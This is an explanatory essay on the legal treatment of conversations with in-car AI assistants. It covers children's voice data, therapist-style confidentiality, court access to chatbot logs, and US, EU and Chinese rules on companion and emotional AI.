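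An assistant could avoid the worst mistakes by responding to the child first. It could say it's sorry this is happening, tell him it isn't his fault, ask whether he is in danger now, and suggest telling someone such as a teacher or school nurse. It should not promise secrecy, which it can't guarantee. It should also be careful about offering to ring a children's helpline, because the call would play through the car's speakers just as his father returned, and the number might stay in his father's phone log.

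The company would then have to decide what to do with the conversation. Hiding it from the shared history could protect the boy, but deleting it could destroy evidence that a child protection worker might need. A trained reviewer could judge the context better than software and contact the authorities if the danger seemed real. But a reviewer who had only a transcript from guest mode might not know who or where the boy was. This is one of the few situations where the anonymity that protects Anna could leave a child without help.

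### US law on children's voice recordings

The main American law on children's data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). It covers online services directed at children under 13, and other services whose operators actually know they are collecting personal information from a child of that age. Operators must generally get a parent's consent, let parents see and delete the data, and keep it only as long as necessary. Since 2013 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, has counted a recording of a child's voice as personal information.

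The closest precedent for a talking car is the case against Amazon over its Alexa voice assistant. In May 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely by default, partly to improve its speech recognition. They also alleged that when parents asked Amazon to delete their children's data, it sometimes deleted the recordings but kept the transcripts. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, delete inactive child profiles, and stop improving its products with data that parents had asked it to delete. It denied breaking the law, and the case was settled without a court ruling on whether it had.

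More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, so Amazon could hardly claim not to know that children used it. A carmaker or AI company can more easily claim that it thought the speaker was the adult account holder. That claim is weaker for Grok, regardless of xAI's policy on children under 13, because the FTC considers what a service offers as well as its terms, and Tesla's menu includes story and trivia modes for children. The legal position is less clear when a child tells a general assistant, "I'm ten". An employee who read that would know the speaker's age, but if only software processed the words, lawyers could argue about whether the company knew it.

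The FTC has since tightened the rules, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rules now cover the voiceprints used in speaker recognition. Companies must have a written policy on how long they keep children's data, and may not keep it indefinitely. They also need separate consent to share this data with third parties, unless sharing it is integral to the service. The FTC has said that disclosing a child's data to train AI is not integral.

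An exception for simple voice requests lets a company record a child's voice without a parent's consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to answer the request, and deletes it immediately afterwards. This clearly covers "Tell me a story about a dragon", but not a conversation in which a child gives their name and school and describes a quarrel at home, particularly if the provider saves it for months.

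COPPA protects children only until they turn 13, although some states have separate laws on companion chatbots. Parents exercise most of the rights under COPPA. This makes sense when the risk comes from a company, but the law may also entitle the father of the boy at the petrol station to ask for his son's recordings.

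## Confidentiality, courts and the laws that apply

COPPA applies when the speaker is a child, but most other law on confidences depends on who is listening. Anna's remark that she has been drinking every night since the divorce would therefore have far more protection if she made it to a therapist than to the AI companion in her car. The table compares the two cases under American law, which varies between states.

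| | Said to a licensed therapist | Said to a car |
|---|---|---|
| Professional secrecy | The therapist can lose a licence for repeating it | Only the company's promises and general consumer law |
| Courtroom privilege | Usually, with exceptions | No established privilege |
| Health-privacy law | Usually applies | Usually doesn't apply |
| Duty to act on danger | Often a duty to report or protect | Usually none, though some states require a referral to a crisis line |

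### Secrecy, privilege and danger

A carmaker's promise to keep conversations private is in a privacy notice that the company wrote and can change, unlike a therapist's duty of secrecy. If the company breaks the promise, a regulator can accuse it of deceiving customers, but the company has no professional licence that it could lose, as a therapist could.

Privilege is a right to keep a conversation out of court when a judge could otherwise demand it. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court protected a police officer's conversations with a licensed social worker, whom she had seen after fatally shooting a man. The court reasoned that people won't speak frankly in therapy if they fear that a court will later hear what they said. The privilege has exceptions. A patient could lose it by suing someone for causing her depression, and some courts admit therapy records in custody disputes.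 *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy* (Lubbe and Epstein, 2025) points out that transcripts of chatbot conversations have no such protection.

Therapists must sometimes break a confidence. They generally have to report suspected child abuse, and in many states they must also act when a patient seriously threatens someone. The duty to act on threats goes back to *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), a California case in which a patient told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman and later killed her. Anna's drinking would probably not trigger either duty by itself, but a therapist who learned she was about to collect her children would want to know whether she had drunk anything that day.

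A company that runs a general assistant usually has no equivalent duty, although lawsuits against OpenAI may change this. In February 2026 an 18-year-old who had used ChatGPT killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 but did not alert the police, and that she opened another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police. Survivors and the provincial government are suing the company for negligence. If they win, AI companies might have to act on threats much as therapists do, but across millions of conversations with people they have never met.

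### Why health-privacy law rarely reaches the car

The main American law on medical privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). It covers health insurers, firms that process medical claims, and doctors, therapists and other providers who bill electronically, as well as contractors that handle patients' data for any of these. It does not protect health information held by others, though many people assume it does.

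A carmaker is none of these, and neither is the company behind a general chatbot. HIPAA would therefore cover Anna's sentence in her therapist's notes but not the same words on a server at Google or xAI. This could change if a hospital paid a carmaker to check on its patients while they drove, because the carmaker would then be a contractor.

Some state laws fill part of the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most companies since 2024, covers health information outside HIPAA, including a company's guesses about someone's health. A company generally needs consent to collect such information for anything beyond the service the customer asked for. Like HIPAA, the act limits what companies do with data but gives Anna no privilege in court.

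### The FBI and the car's emergency line

Investigators were interested in car microphones long before cars had AI. Around 2001, the FBI asked a company that ran an emergency and navigation service for luxury cars to help it listen to people in one of the cars. The service had a mode for recovering stolen cars that let the company open a phone connection to the car and hear the people inside without their knowledge. The company obeyed the first 30-day court order, resisted the next, and eventually appealed.

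Judge Berzon (2003) wrote the majority opinion in *In the Matter of the Application of the United States* for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. She found that wiretap law could oblige the company to help, because it provided a communication service and only it could open the line. But the law also requires "a minimum of interference" with the customer's service, and this surveillance shut the service down. While the FBI listened, the navigation and roadside assistance buttons did not work. The emergency button only sent a tone down the open line, and the company worried that nobody would answer it if only the FBI was listening.

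The company won on that ground alone. Judge Tallman dissented on the question of interference in *United States for an Order Authorizing the Roving Interception of Oral Communications*, but agreed that the company could be required to assist. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Auto communications systems permit secret eavesdropping* (2003) repeats a New York Times report that the ruling left the door "wide open" to this kind of wiretap.

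A modern car can probably send audio over its data connection while the maps and emergency call still work. If so, the company's winning argument would no longer apply. But the 2003 system already had a listening mode, and whether a court could make a company build one is a separate question. Investigators also need to show probable cause, and the law limits such orders to certain serious crimes, so Anna's ex-husband couldn't get an order for a custody case.

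### Getting hold of saved conversations

Saved conversations are easier to obtain than live ones. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so the opposing lawyer could ask Anna for her conversations about alcohol. Police with a search warrant can take saved conversations from a phone, a computer or possibly the car. Police or litigants can also seek them from the company that stores them.

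The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars many communication companies from disclosing the contents of customers' messages except in listed circumstances, such as when police have a warrant. An ordinary subpoena in a civil case is not one of those circumstances. Congress wrote the Act with services such as email in mind, where one person writes to another, and it is unclear whether it covers someone talking to a company's software.

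US district judge Jacqueline Scott Corley considered this in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits on 3 December 2026. OpenAI had cited the Act among its reasons for keeping the killer's conversations sealed. According to The Canadian Press, she found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She ordered the release of the conversations on 8 December, apart from those about weapons and explosives. Another court could still apply the Act after hearing better arguments. The user in this case was also dead, and nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in the material, whereas Anna would be alive to object.

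Deleting a conversation may not erase it if a court has ordered the company to keep it. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output, including conversations users had deleted, because it might be evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that a second judge upheld the order that June. The duty to keep new material ended in the autumn, but Willison (2025) notes that the logs already saved remained accessible. In January 2026 a judge confirmed that OpenAI must hand over 20 million of its logs, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Can’t Escape Production Of 20M Chat Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Most of the users affected by these orders had nothing to do with the dispute. A court could make a similar order against a company that stores conversations from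 cars, and the company would then have to keep them even if it had promised to delete them within 30 days.

A company's terms can also weaken a user's legal position. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked a judge in August 2026 to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the user had accepted terms that let it disclose prompts to third parties.

### The 2026 rulings on privilege

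The best-known ruling on whether conversations with a chatbot can stay confidential in court came in a fraud case. Bradley Heppner, a company executive, was charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write reports on how he might defend himself, and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents that recorded these exchanges. His lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege protected the documents.

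Judge Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected the argument in February for three reasons:

- Claude is not a lawyer, and privilege requires "a trusting human relationship" with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client.
- The exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it collect them, train its models on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.
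- Heppner wasn't seeking legal advice from Claude, which tells users that it can't give any. Rakoff considered this a closer question.

The decision concerns lawyers, not therapists, and other courts don't have to follow it. But the first two reasons would apply fairly directly to Anna. Grok's Therapist mode has no licence, and Google warns users that people review some conversations with Gemini. Anna might believe she was speaking in confidence, but Rakoff looked at the terms users had accepted.

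He left open the possibility that Claude might have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had told Heppner to use it. By the same logic, if a therapist asked Anna to talk through her cravings with an assistant between sessions, the therapist's privilege might cover those conversations. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that conversations with an assistant prescribed by a clinician would have a stronger claim to confidentiality than conversations with one that came with the car.

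Other judges have been more protective of chatbot users' privacy, at least when the users represent themselves. In *Assini v Hayward*, a New York business dispute, one side subpoenaed OpenAI for a defendant's ChatGPT records, and Justice Fischer (2026) blocked the subpoena in June. She relied on *Morgan v. V2X*, in which a federal judge in Colorado found it "entirely reasonable" to expect some privacy from an AI tool even when a company stores the information. A Michigan court had reached a similar result in *Warner v. Gilbarco* in February. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* quotes that court's view that these programs are "tools, not persons", so typing a secret into one doesn't disclose it to another person.

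These rulings offer Anna limited help because they apply the work product doctrine, which protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit, and do not create a general privilege for talking to AI. The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate* argues that the Michigan decision and Heppner don't conflict, since they apply the same doctrine to different situations. If Anna represented herself in the custody case and rehearsed in the car what she would tell the judge, the doctrine might protect the rehearsal, but it would not protect an unhappy remark on the school run.

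The law could also change quickly, because trial courts made all of these decisions. The losing side in the New York case intends to appeal, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

### What regulators punished GM for

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against General Motors (GM) over its handling of drivers' data, but the data was about where and how people drove, not what they said. The agency alleged that GM used a misleading sign-up process for its OnStar service, collected precise locations and driving behaviour from millions of vehicles, and sold this data without drivers' consent. The FTC announced a proposed order on 16 January 2025, as Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against GM and OnStar* notes, and made it final a year later.

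The order bans GM from giving this data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' express consent before collecting or sharing data from their cars, with some exceptions such as sending a location to the emergency services. It must let all American customers request a copy of their data and ask for its deletion.

California announced its own settlement with GM on 8 May 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) alleges that between 2020 and 2024 GM sold the names, contact details, locations and driving behaviour of hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis. GM's privacy policy had stated that the company did not sell such data. The brokers wanted the data to rate drivers for insurers. Californians' premiums did not rise as a result, probably because the state bars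 insurers from using driving data to set rates, but drivers elsewhere had no such protection.

GM agreed to pay $12.75 million, subject to a court's approval. That is less than the roughly $20 million GM reportedly made from these sales nationwide, though the penalty covers only one state. GM also has 180 days to delete the driving data it still holds, except for data it keeps for some internal uses or with drivers' consent.

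The California case is the more useful precedent for conversations. It was the state's first to enforce data minimisation, the rule that a company may not keep data it no longer needs and then find another use for it. GM collected locations to run OnStar, then kept and sold them. A company that recorded Anna's voice to answer her and later used the recording to judge her as an insurance risk would be doing something similar with far more sensitive material. But neither case decided whether that would be illegal. Regulators learned of GM's sales only after The New York Times reported them.

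### Illinois and the word "therapist"

Illinois passed one of the strictest American laws on AI therapy in August 2025, and it took effect immediately. Under the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions on its own or detect emotions. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

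The law defines therapy as a service to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. An assistant that assesses Anna's drinking and sets her a programme of exercises might be offering therapy, but one that only tells her it's sorry she is having a hard time probably isn't. Grok's Therapist mode is at greater legal risk than Gemini because a regulator could treat the menu entry as an offer of therapy, though Tesla could reply that the mode is only a conversational style.

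A company may be able to satisfy a rule like this just by changing a label. If Tesla renamed the mode "Good Listener" but kept its instructions, drivers would hear the same replies. The new name would still be an improvement, because fewer people in trouble would mistake the mode for professional help.

### California's companion chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots whether or not they offer therapy. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user’s social needs", including by having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several conversations.

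Voice assistants have an exemption, which the legislature seems to have written with smart speakers in mind. To qualify, a product must meet all of these conditions:

- It is a stand-alone consumer electronic device that works as a speaker and voice command interface.
- It acts as a voice-activated virtual assistant.
- It does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.
- It does not generate outputs likely to elicit emotional responses in the user.

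An in-car assistant may fail the first condition, that the device be "stand-alone", regardless of how it handles memory or emotion. A smart speaker is a separate object, while a car's assistant is part of the car, and Android Auto runs on a phone. A carmaker could argue that the dashboard system is close enough, but the term fits poorly with something built into a vehicle.

Persistent memory matters for the third condition, but how much depends on what the assistant remembers. An assistant that recalls Anna's preferred seat temperature has a record of her but hardly a relationship with her. One that asks how she has been since a quarrel is acting as a friend would. A saved history that Anna can read but the assistant never uses falls somewhere in between. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that California's definition, unlike New York's,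 doesn't mention retaining a user's history. An assistant without a memory feature could therefore count as a companion in California, for example if it had a constant personality and the driver came back to it every day.

The fourth condition is harder still to meet. Condolences such as "I'm so sorry about your mother" are likely to elicit an emotional response, and are meant to. If the condition is read literally, a good joke or repeated wrong directions could also breach it. A court would probably read it more narrowly, but any assistant that can discuss a bereavement for half an hour seems likely to fail. The law firm ZwillGen takes a similar view of the exemptions in general, reading them as not covering systems that can engage with emotional subjects.

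An assistant that loses the exemption is a companion chatbot only if it also fits the main definition. The table applies both tests to some possible assistants. No court is known to have ruled on a car assistant, so the results are only likely readings of the law.

| Assistant | Voice-device exemption | Companion chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the temperature and places calls | Possible, if the car's system counts as stand-alone | No |
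| Does the same and remembers the driver's settings | Possible, for the same reason | Very unlikely |
| Discusses anything but forgets it after the journey | Doubtful, because its replies may be emotional | Arguable |
| Discusses anything and asks later about past troubles | No | Probably |
| Plays a romantic partner over many journeys | No | Almost certainly |

The main definition depends on what a system is capable of, so an assistant can meet it even though most drivers only ask for directions. Google could also cite a separate exemption for bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but it is hard to argue that an assistant that invites people to talk about anything is used only for such purposes.

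A company whose assistant is covered by the law must have and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law does not require the assistant to place a call, suggest stopping the car or alert anyone, so the company decides whether it does any of these for a driver in danger. The law mentions a "notification" and a crisis text line, neither of which suits a driver, but a carmaker could presumably comply by having the assistant speak the referral.

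If the company knows that the user is a minor, the assistant must tell them that it is AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and have reasonable safeguards against sexual content. Nearly all school runs are shorter than three hours. As under COPPA, the company may not "know" that the user is a minor when a child uses a parent's account. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can already sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

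The law covers whoever makes the chatbot available to a user in California. In a Tesla, that might be Tesla, xAI or both, and a driver could have trouble finding out whose crisis procedure applies.

California is still adding to these rules. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed more laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). New California laws usually take effect the following January, so those limits probably do not apply yet. A separate proposal, SB 300, would tighten the companion chatbot law's rules on sexual material for minors. GovBuddy's *SB 300* still described it as a bill on 1 September.

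### Europe's rules on health and emotion

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force in Europe since 2018, counts any personal data that reveals someone's physical or mental health as health data, whoever holds it. A company needs explicit consent or another listed justification to process it. Anna's remark about nightly drinking would plausibly qualify even when a carmaker holds it. "I'm sad today" is less certain to qualify, since sadness isn't an illness, but a profile that labelled her as depressed would be health data even if the label was wrong.

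Consent is difficult in a car because people other than the driver are affected. The driver can agree on the screen when setting up the assistant, but if a passenger mentions a friend's chemotherapy, neither the passenger nor the absent friend has agreed to anything. The GDPR also doesn't make these conversations privileged in court, so European courts can still order people and companies to produce evidence under national rules.

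The EU's AI Act adds rules on emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The definition doesn't cover tiredness or pain, and the Act's preamble gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots and drivers. Since February 2025 the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A lorry driver is at work in the cab, so software that is legal in a family car can be illegal there.

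| What the software does | In a private car | In a lorry driver's cab |
|---|---|---|
| Detects drowsiness from the eyes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Infers sadness from the face or voice | Allowed, if the driver is told | Banned, unless for medical or safety reasons |
| Infers sadness from a transcript alone | Outside the ban, but the GDPR applies | Outside the ban, but the GDPR applies |

The European Commission's guidelines interpret the safety exception narrowly. They do not accept general monitoring of stress at work or software that looks for burnout or depression, though an employer might claim that the exception applies because a sad driver is a dangerous one. The rules treat workers differently because they can't easily refuse. A private driver who dislikes the feature can turn it off, but a lorry driver may fear losing their job for doing so, particularly if a manager can see the results.

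The bottom row of the table is a large gap, because a driver's words alone can be enough to show that they are miserable.

Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required that anyone who uses an emotion recognition system tell the people exposed to it. The Act classes emotion recognition systems that it doesn't ban as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Those duties were also due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, so carmakers may not have to meet them yet.

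### China's rules on human-like AI

China has gone further than California in regulating emotional conversation. Its internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025, and a final version appears to have taken effect on 15 July 2026. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally through text, images, sound or video. NIO's Nomi could well fit that description, though a voice assistant that only opens the windows would not.

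The draft required companies to watch for extreme emotions and signs of dependence, and to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If someone clearly spoke of suicide, a human had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also required separate consent before a company trained its models on users' sensitive conversations, and let users delete their chat history.

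Having a person take over the conversation offers more help than having the AI recite a phone number, but it also requires more surveillance. To detect dependence, a company has to analyse how people feel and how often they come back, which is information a driver might not want anyone to keep.

### Should the rules be stricter?

The case for stricter rules is that a carmaker whose assistant sounds trustworthy can gain the kind of trust patients place in therapists, and collect the data, without accepting any of the duties therapists accept in return. The California Legislature's analysis of the companion chatbot bill lists the American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch and Common Sense Media among the bill's supporters.

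The technology industry has mostly objected to how broad such laws are. A coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed the California bill. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warns that the bill could cover a bank's chatbot that helps with money worries or an encouraging study assistant. Newsom signed that bill but vetoed a stricter one on children's use of AI in 2025. In his veto message, he supported its aim but objected to "such broad restrictions" on conversational AI.

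This objection has some force in cars. The voice-device exemption gives carmakers a reason to make their assistants cold, and a company that wants to avoid the law could have its assistant answer every mention of grief with an offer to play the radio. That would reduce the company's legal risk and perhaps the driver's distraction, but a lonely driver would get less support than today's assistants offer. A better rule might let the assistant be kind and restrict what the company does with the conversation afterwards.

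Altman suggested in 2025 that conversations with AI should have a legal privilege of their own. Robbins, in *Against an AI Privilege*, considers this premature under present conditions, and Rakoff cited the essay in *Heppner*. Privilege protects relationships in which a professional has duties and faces discipline, but an AI company could claim the same secrecy without those obligations. The privilege could also hide the company's own mistakes. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, a central question is how ChatGPT answered a user who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health. A broad privilege might have kept those answers from the families who are suing.

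Requiring companies to delete personal conversations quickly would be simpler, because nobody can subpoena a recording that no longer exists. It would protect Anna from her ex-husband's lawyer without asking a judge to decide whether a car is like a therapist. But like privilege, it could leave her without the evidence she needed if the assistant had given her dangerous advice.
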